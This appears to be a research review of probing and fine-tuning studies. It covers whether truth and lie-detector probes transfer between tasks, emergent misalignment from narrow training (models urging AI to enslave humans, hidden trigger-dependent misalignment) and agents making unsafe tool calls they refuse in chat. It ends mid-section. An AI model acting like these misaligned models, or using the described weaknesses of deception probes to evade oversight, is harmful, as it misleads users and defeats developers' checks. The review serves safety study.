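The false statements in a typical dataset contradict well-known facts, so a model can usually distinguish them from true ones. But if a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer without any internal sign that it is false. A probe can predict such errors only from indirect evidence, such as signs that the question is difficult or that the model is uncertain.

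That evidence can be superficial. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that the length of a programming prompt alone predicts better than chance whether the model's code will pass its tests. The study therefore removed the linear effect of length from the activations before probing them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising hard questions. Activations from early in the model's reasoning only slightly improved predictions of correctness across questions once question difficulty was known, but they still helped to distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

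A correctness probe may also detect the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* by having four instruction-tuned models answer maths problems and questions about film actors, then asking each model whether its answers were correct. The informative cases were correct answers that the model confidently judged wrong and wrong answers that it confidently judged correct. Among these, a probe for correctness should score the correct answers higher, while a probe for the model's judgement should score the wrong answers higher.

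Lu computed a direction from correctness labels alone in one subject, maths or films, and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers it had rejected. When Lu estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, only the self-judgement direction transferred between the subjects. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 every time.

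This result shows that a probe can transfer well between tasks without detecting the property named in its labels. It doesn't prove that the models lack a general correctness signal. The two labels are exact opposites in these cases, so even a small amount of self-judgement in the correctness direction would lower that direction's score. Lu also selected confident disagreements, which may be rare in practice.

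### Correctness probes that do not transfer

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using the activation at the end of each answer. They studied three models of up to eight billion parameters on seven datasets covering general knowledge, questions about a supplied text, biology and maths. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), but in most other combinations they performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the target dataset.

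The probes' directions also differed between tasks. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, though the cosine was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well. The paper's title calls the directions orthogonal, which overstates this result. Random directions in a space this large have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.3 would indicate a clear relation.

In another test, the researchers trained sparse probes by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Each probe therefore uses only some of the 3,584 numbers in an activation. The sparse probes worked as well as the earlier ones, but most pairs of datasets had less than 15 per cent of those numbers in common. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because when several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep one and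 drop the rest, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps. A useful baseline would be the overlap between sparse probes trained on two halves of the same dataset.

The experiments with mixtures are more convincing. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Another probe was trained on labelled examples from the seventh dataset, but its direction had to be a weighted sum of the directions for the other six. It still did worse than the unrestricted probe, so those six directions did not contain everything needed for the seventh task. A set of 16 small neural networks, with a gate to choose between them, transferred no better than a linear probe.

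A probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialist probes. However, adding up the specialists' weights worked about as well as this joint training. One would expect this if the joint probe were mostly a sum of unrelated directions.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for answers that the model did not write itself. The researchers presented questions with correct and incorrect candidate answers and used the average difference between the activations for the two as the direction for each task. In two small models, the directions for science questions, a school biology exam and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) had cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 with one another. In a third, they were partly aligned. The direction for science questions helped with exam questions from related subjects but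 not with TruthfulQA. Kim and Lee also found nearly orthogonal subspaces for different benchmarks.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues found much broader transfer, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as an inference from "if A then B";
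- fictional, such as what Frodo carried to Mordor;
- ethical, where the model's reply says whether a described action is wrong.

The study presented most of the statements as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact, and averaged the activations over the reply. A probe trained on any of the five types worked well on the others. For example, one trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Each probe was trained on only one type, so it could not have worked by summing a separate, unrelated direction for each type.

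The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science or maths question, then repeated it with a short biography in which an expert endorsed a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest examples, the expert endorsed the answer the model had already given.

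This may not be lying, because a model might reasonably change its mind when an expert disagrees. Llama gave in more often when it had been less confident, as it would if it were honestly deferring. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the first answer had a probability above 0.5, and when they instead kept only cases where it was correct. These filters make honest deference less likely but don't rule it out. A probe trained on this dataset might also detect that the user disagreed with the model, since that happened in all the lies and none of the honest examples.

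In the other dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe that detected literal truth perfectly would score 0 on these labels. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored near 0.5, so they did not track literal truth consistently in this setting either. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which would be 0.72 with the labels reversed. Part of what it learned was therefore probably literal truth with the opposite sign.

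*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that in models trained by reward to deceive, a probe fitted in the wrong context can fail even though the information about what is true is still present. A probe fitted on honest and deceptive contexts together recovers it.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of data together, and it worked on every kind. It can't have relied on literal truth alone, because it had to score true statements higher in ordinary conversation and false ones higher in the role-play. It may have detected a general signal that the model is saying something the user would not expect from an honest reply, or it may have combined several more specific signals.

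### Why perpendicular probes can agree

The usual cosine treats every dimension of activation space equally, but activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 of Llama's 8,192 dimensions account for most of the variation in their data. Differences between two probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their scores. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine,

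cos(*w*₁, *w*₂; Σ) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. It records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the probes are at right angles. The weighted calculation gives

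- numerator: 100 · 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 · (−1) = 99;
- denominator: √(100 + 1) · √(100 + 1) = 101.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the test data. Here it is 99/101, or 0.98. Both probes depend almost entirely on the first dimension, so they rank nearly all examples the same way.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between their probes accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC (*R*² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), found an *R*² above 0.93 in other models and layers, and for other properties such as gender. The ordinary cosine's *R*² fell as low as 0.06.

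They also explain why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let *s* be the distance between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If the scores follow a bell curve and the classes are equally large, the AUROC is Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a probe trained on the new task can separate the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately *s*/√(4 + *s*²). The two formulas give these values:

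| Separation *s* | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Both quantities level off as the separation grows, so they stay roughly in proportion. The relationship is weaker for probes based on a difference of averages (*R*² = 0.79).

The Mahalanobis cosine can't predict transfer to a task without labels, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from that task. Anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly. The measure does help to explain why a probe transfers. It also shows that a low ordinary cosine, like those reported by Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues, is poor evidence that two probes disagree. The probes' failures to transfer in those studies are better evidence because they don't depend on how one measures the angle.

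### General and specific directions

To look for general and specific truth directions in the same activations, Ying and colleagues applied null-space projection, the repeated removal of directions, in two stages:

1. Apply the procedure to all domains together, which yields several general directions.
2. With the general directions removed, do the same separately for each domain. The directions found now should be specific to that domain.

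Between these stages they also removed directions that some domains shared. The first general direction classified between 85 and 100 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the domain. Each domain-specific direction worked well in its own domain but was close to chance in most others.

This order of removal doesn't show whether the domains share the general directions. A joint probe may just add up unrelated directions from each domain, as in the invented example earlier. Removing the domain-specific directions first would be a stricter test. Finding several general directions doesn't rule out such sums, because each domain may have several directions of its own.

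Another experiment gives stronger evidence of partial sharing. The researchers used a method called LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. New probes trained on the other types still worked perfectly on those types. They also transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which type had been erased. Some truth directions therefore seem to be shared by several domains but not all.

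To find out whether the directions affect what a model says, the researchers added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. They measured log *P*(correct) − log *P*(wrong), which on average rose by 0.05 with the specific directions and fell by 0.07 with the general one. If the logarithms are natural, this corresponds to raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent and lowering it by about 7 per cent.

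The specific directions steered the model more effectively, although the general direction had an effect of similar size, opposite to the one intended. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. All the effects were small, and steering mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already preferred. The factual test also favoured directions that came from factual statements, so it is not a fair test of a direction meant to cover every kind of honesty.

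### Layers, negation and instructions

Whether a truth probe transfers also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negations such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was close to 0 on negations, although the probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would produce this result, because the two don't match in a true negation.

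The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent and the other for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in higher layers the direction that does not reverse became dominant.

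Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred better to negated statements in more capable models. Probes trained on ordinary statements did better than chance on negations in none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They probed the 8B model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so some of the failures in smaller models may come from the choice of layer. In the 8B model, probes also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" in several topics.

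Probes work less well when the model has to calculate whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Probes for sums with one operation transferred well to facts about cities, with an average of 0.96 at layer 25, but their performance dropped sharply on sums with two or three operations. A truth probe may fail on a harder task because the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true when the researchers record the activation.

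Instructions can also change the direction. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement, the probe's direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Probes for two differently worded questions about correctness were closely aligned. These comparisons use the ordinary cosine, but in some layers transfer also dropped sharply between prompts with and without the question. But adding the question raised transfer from one-step sums to simple facts, from 0.96 to 1.0. Perhaps it causes the model to evaluate different kinds of statement more similarly.

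### The effect of post-training

Post-training weakens the signal that sycophantic lying shares with other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four types of statement, leaving out the ethical ones, and tested them on sycophantic lying. In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, the AUROC was 0.74, so the signal was only partly shared even before post-training. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

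A smaller Llama model showed the same tendency. In two Qwen models, the separation appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so the effect may depend partly on how the probe is trained.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change could help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. If a model no longer represents agreeing with a user's false claim as a falsehood, whatever discourages it from making false statements may not discourage it from agreeing. The causal link is speculative, because post-training may separately teach a model to defer to users and to represent conversations in a new way. One test would be to train a model to resist users' false claims and check whether its signal for sycophancy moves back towards its signal for other falsehoods.

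### How far the two studies still disagree

Azizian's and Ying's teams measured different things, so much of the apparent contradiction disappears when one compares their methods.

| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model's own answers | Mostly prepared statements, plus the model's own sycophantic answers |
| Label | Answer matches the reference | Statement is true, or reply is honest |
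| Typical falsehood | A mistake by the model | A claim the model can probably recognise as false |
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Main activation | End of the answer, last layer | Average over the reply, middle layer |

A model can use the same signal to recognise that a triangle does not have four sides and that Berlin is not the capital of France. It is less likely to use a shared signal for an arithmetic error and a wrong guess about a disease, because it may not have detected either mistake. The differences in model size and layer could also matter, although Azizian and colleagues got similar results at 75 per cent of the model's depth.

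The truth signal found in factual statements partly transfers to a model's own answers. Bao and colleagues trained a probe only on factual statements and used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of all the answers, and filtering raised the share that were correct from 55.3 to 64.1 per cent. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93 per cent of the correct answers, but also about 65 per cent of the wrong ones.

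The two teams still disagree about why a probe trained on all the data together works well. Azizian and colleagues see the probe as a sum of separate directions, while Ying and colleagues see it as evidence of a general direction, though they acknowledge that a sum could explain why it fails to steer the model. Each of their five types of statement transfers well to the others, which supports a common signal. For the two kinds of lying, and for correctness on dissimilar tasks, the current evidence fits a sum at least as well as a common signal.

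In a decisive experiment, researchers would use the same model and the same set of tasks to record whether prepared statements were true, whether the model's own answers were correct and whether the model believed them. They could then leave out one task at a time and test which of the three signals transferred to it from the other tasks.

### Lie detectors on new tasks

A lie detector and an error detector need different signals. Lying means saying something one believes to be false, so a lie detector should track the model's beliefs. The signal that transferred in Lu's experiments, the model's judgement of its own answer, is suitable for detecting lies. It would be a poor error detector, because it would miss wrong answers that the model confidently believes.

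Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on both difficult kinds of lying, but they warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new forms of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that detectors with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests became fragile when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles raised the average AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles left out of the training. There is less evidence that varied training data helps with new reasons for lying.

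Developers might try to compensate by accepting only answers with a very high score. Azizian and colleagues tested this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that should let through at most a chosen share of wrong answers, here 30 per cent. They applied it to tasks the probes had not been trained on, and the table shows the averages over those tasks.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
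|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 34% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 56% |
| Version for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Ordinary conformal prediction accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers at the 80th percentile of the test results, well above the limit. The version for several tasks accepted 23 per cent at that point, but it also rejected most correct answers. If a model gave 600 correct and 400 wrong answers, this version would, at its average rates, accept 144 correct and 36 wrong ones. This means 80 per cent of the accepted answers would be correct, but the user would lose 456 correct answers.

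A stricter threshold can't fix a probe that ranks lies above honest answers. Before relying on a detector in a new task, developers need labelled examples of honest and dishonest replies from that task, including cases where the user expects a false answer or has already endorsed one.

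## How training on one narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

Models often fail to use a fact outside the language or question format in which they learned it, but training can change their general behaviour much more widely. The strongest known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow set of bad examples also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Insecure code and its controls

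In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the response did not mention it.

The model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new coding requests. It also gave illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. When it was asked eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, another model judged 20 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

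That rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions. The rate also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found a rate of about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1 and almost no effect in weaker models.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to write insecure code can't be enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the responses imply. It is malicious to slip a security flaw into someone's program, but not to give a teacher the flawed example they asked for.

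Another control shows that models don't have a single disposition to be harmful. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, while those trained on insecure code mostly went on refusing explicitly harmful requests. (Refusals have transfer problems of their own, especially when a model uses tools.)

Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports also causes misalignment, as insecure code does, at rates of up to 40 per cent. Even number sequences can cause it, if the model that wrote them was instructed to be evil and so produced numbers such as 666 more often.

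### A persona subspace that exists before training

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere. The training data may serve as evidence about the kind of author the model should imitate, so that fine-tuning adjusts a representation of the author that the model already uses in every domain. Alternatively, some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task may happen to affect other behaviour too. Only the first explanation requires a common structure to exist before fine-tuning.

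Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 5,120 numbers in each activation, using the following procedure:

1. Have the model write a response under a neutral system prompt.
2. Run the model on this response twice, first after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, then after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other and average over the response. Since the words are identical, the difference reflects who is supposed to be speaking.
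4. Repeat this with other descriptions, and find the four directions that best account for the differences.

The result is a four-dimensional "persona subspace" for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. The overlap between two such subspaces is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4,

where the θs are the angles between them. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, compared with 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random subspaces. This alone is not very remarkable, because subspaces for formal and casual style overlapped even more, at 0.801. Any contrast that means much the same in every domain will score high. However, the directions common to the persona subspaces lay mostly outside those for style, with an overlap of 0.182.

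The interventions are better evidence. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with each result next to its own comparison.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.7 with no intervention, 27.5 with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from the activations of a model that is already misaligned | About a third lower | No reduction with a random subspace |
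| Add it to the activations of the untouched model | Up to 45.4 | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove it from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6 | 26.7 with no intervention |

The first and third rows put the subspace under "common and used", at least for this model. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which may be why the misalignment didn't spread. The score for following the bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish removing a misaligned persona from removing the ability to represent a character.

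Nadaf also failed to replicate the teaching control's result in the models' answers. Models trained on ordinary insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and those trained on the teaching version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, which estimated how the first training step would change the probabilities of misaligned answers. Nadaf studied only one model, and cites other work in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in open models.

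### Why the gradient result matters

Nadaf filtered out the part of each weight update during training that would have made components write differently into the persona subspace. This made no difference to misalignment, even though removing the subspace from the activations had prevented it completely. The model learned the narrow task about as well as it did without the filter.

A likely reason is that a component's output depends on its input as well as its weights:

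output = *W* · *x*.

The filter keeps training from changing the part of *W* that writes into the persona subspace, but training can still change the input *x*. Suppose a late-layer component adds 0.5 units along a persona direction for every unit of signal it receives. If training makes earlier layers send four units instead of one, the component's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2, even though its own weights have not changed.

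Two tasks can therefore share a disposition in their activations even though training writes it into the weights along different directions. This makes the disposition harder to remove. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the persona out of the weights after training, and all three failed. After one edit, making the model misaligned again took no more of the persona vector than it had before the edit.

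The gradient experiment trained only two kinds of weight matrix, while the activation experiment trained seven, so the two aren't perfectly comparable. The gradient experiment also doesn't show that the weights have nothing in common. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the subspace, 11.5 per cent of answers were still misaligned, so updates along it can contribute to misalignment even though they aren't necessary. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified important weights in one harmful domain and removed them before fine-tuning on another. This reduced emergent misalignment, which suggests that the domains depend on some of the same weights.

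### Villains in web text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared versions of four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some were trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and others on good advice from the same domains. When asked unrelated questions, the models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

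The researchers then looked for features that were more active in the misaligned models. Many were unrelated to harm, but others responded to sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to get an assistant to drop its restrictions. Features for refusal and for the assistant's identity became less active. They chose about 30 candidates per model and added each one separately to the activations of models trained on good advice. A fifth of the candidates produced misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature for a harmful persona made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, a higher share than fine-tuning had produced.

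Strengthening an assistant feature in a misaligned Llama model also cut its rate of misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. But suppressing the features that induced misalignment most strongly did not always remove it. Different features also produced different kinds of harmful answer, such as dreams of world domination or rigid views about gender. There seem to be several misaligned personas, and nobody has established how these features relate to Nadaf's subspace.

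To find out where the features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated the features. Pages near the top included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion pieces. Because the models' training data is not public, the ranking can't prove that this kind of text created the features.

Fine-tuning on these pages mostly made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages kept the models coherent, but up to 10.4 per cent of their answers were misaligned. For the same model and settings, the figure was 4.0 per cent when the questions and answers were based on random pages. One interpretation the researchers offer is that the persona already exists and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role.

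Training on human writing can also cause misalignment if the writing is in the form of answers to questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and those with the most upvotes caused it to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers don't imply a malicious author, so some of the effect may come from a more general loss of safety training.

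### Why models learn the broad solution

Models trained on bad medical advice also give bad advice on other subjects. A group led by Anna Soligo has studied why, and *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of its findings. In 2025 the group reported that models trained on different narrow datasets shift their activations in nearly the same direction. In 2026 it argued that models learn the broad behaviour because it is easier to reach by training than behaviour limited to the training topic.

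Nadaf's measurements are consistent with the first finding. The activation changes from training on medical, financial or sports advice had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the model.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives a more detailed summary of the argument about ease of learning: the broad solution is more stable, gives a lower training error and has more influence on text of the kind used in pretraining. This makes sense if the model already has a general harmful persona. It can fit bad medical advice by strengthening that persona everywhere. To restrict the change to medicine, it also has to learn when not to use the persona, and training only on bad medical advice doesn't reward it for that.

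Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs that avoided the broad solution. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, but no run produced a meaningfully less misaligned model with similar or lower training error. This fits Soligo's account, though Zhang and colleagues varied only the learning rate schedule.

Another explanation is that narrow training weakens good behaviour instead of activating a bad persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that safe behaviour in different domains depends on shared directions, so training on insecure code suppresses them and makes the model less safe elsewhere too. The two explanations are compatible, and Vetter and colleagues found both kinds of change. But weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, which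 had no safety training to lose. However, they had to embed the questions in code to get usable answers, and some of those answers were hard to tell from ordinary insecure code.

### Training on answers the model knows are wrong

The newest results show that fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, which they sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid is a mild error, and describing it as floating in the Gulf of Mexico is an extreme one. With wrong maths answers, misalignment rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme.

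After training, the models gave the wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned higher probabilities to the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that this conflict causes the misalignment. In these datasets, though, disbelief increases with absurdity, and a model might learn from absurd answers to play a ridiculous or unhelpful character.

A second experiment separates the two better. The researchers took twelve recent facts that the model already knew and made two datasets for each, both asserting the same false outcome. For the first dataset, the model that wrote the answers was told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, it was given a coherent description of a world in which the outcome was true. The researchers removed both prompts before training. The second dataset caused less misalignment for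 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first, misalignment increased with how strongly a truth probe still favoured the true fact, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier.

This fits the idea that models respond to implied intent, since asserting something one believes to be false is lying. The evidence that belief is the cause is still mostly correlational. The two datasets also differ in wording, but wording alone can't be the cause, because training on matched true versions did not produce misalignment.

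These results are a warning for knowledge editing, which often leaves the old fact accessible through some question formats. Developers can't easily screen for the problem, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 per cent of each of these false-fact datasets. Comparing the datasets with "persona vectors", which are directions for eight traits such as dishonesty, revealed the falsehood but did not show which of the two datasets would cause more misalignment.

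### Which questions the misalignment reaches

Broad misalignment varies from question to question. Zhang and colleagues scored how harmless misaligned models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the averages for individual questions could range from 73 to 99. The training data also affects the kind of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful actions.

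Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's activations before the narrow training could predict which questions would go wrong. They ran the original model on each question, without an answer, and described the activation *a* by its squared projections

(*a* · *d*)²

on 150 random directions *d*. A simple linear model then used these numbers to predict how harmless the answer would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of its fitting, it explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation, depending on the case. Activations from the base model and from the instruction-tuned model both worked.

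This has limited use as a forecast because, although the activations come from before the training, fitting the linear model requires harmlessness scores from after it. A developer would have to fine-tune the model and judge its answers to many questions before estimating the results for others. Some of the predictive power may also come from recognising questions that invite harmful answers from any model, though the misaligned models' scores correlated only weakly with the base model's, at about 0.3 on average.

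### Misalignment that depends on context

A model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies that developers had proposed. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to ordinary questions and to versions containing a cue from the training. The first row covers one question, about boredom on a road trip or a fishing trip, and the other rows are averages.

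| Model and training | Ordinary | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1 |

In the second and third rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Mixing in harmless data hid the misalignment, while long training on harmless data afterwards removed nearly all of it.

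The safe recipes in the training data penalised broadly harmful behaviour, and the model partly confined its harmful behaviour to fish. But the model still generalised from poisonous ingredients to bad advice about fishing trips and maritime careers, so the misalignment remained much broader than the examples.

The result in the last row weakens the original teaching control. Models trained on the control's data became misaligned when a question came with a similar, innocent teaching request, while models trained on secure code did not. In GPT-4o the effect was only 0.3 per cent, so it may depend on the model. An innocent explanation in the training data seems to limit where the misalignment appears, but doesn't always prevent it.

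Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Dubiński and colleagues used this instruction while training GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. After training, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so almost every time they received the training instruction. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, which shows that the wording had become a trigger regardless of its meaning.

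Together with the experiments on persona subspaces, these results suggest that a model can use the same misaligned persona across domains even though only particular prompts activate it. Developers therefore have to test a fine-tuned model with prompts that imitate each part of its training data.

### Whether good behaviour spreads too

There is some evidence that training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on answers that followed a written set of ethical principles. Training on a narrow selection of topics also made the model safer in categories left out of the training data. The principles that worked best on familiar cases were not always the best on more distant ones, so a good score close to the training data is a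 limited guide to performance further from it. This transfer is also more modest than emergent misalignment, because the untrained categories were still about safety.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues note that such examples can come from a narrow task in a different domain. But those tests did not cover misalignment that appears only with a cue, and Dubiński and colleagues still found a little of it after training on 10,000 harmless chats.

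It is hard to compare how widely good and bad traits spread. An ordinary assistant already gives almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so training it on good advice can't improve its score much. A fair comparison would start from a model with a moderate rate of harmful answers, train copies on equal amounts of good and bad advice in one domain, and measure the change in other domains. None of these studies made that comparison, and they provide little evidence about traits unrelated to safety, such as patience or curiosity.

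## Why refusals learned in chat can fail when the model uses tools

Training on bad medical advice can make a model harmful in areas the training never covered, but refusal training does not always generalize so broadly. A model that has learned to decline harmful requests in conversation may carry out the same requests once it has tools.

A tool is a program the model can use, such as one that sends a payment or retrieves a patient's record. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt, usually as schemas, which are structured descriptions of each tool's name, purpose and inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, and other software runs it. Developers call a model set up this way an agent.

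### From refusing to acting

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusals carry over. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: as ordinary chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply. A call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by placing a trade without the required approval. The main measure was

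gap = (harmful requests refused in chat but answered with an unsafe call when tools were available) / (harmful requests refused in chat).

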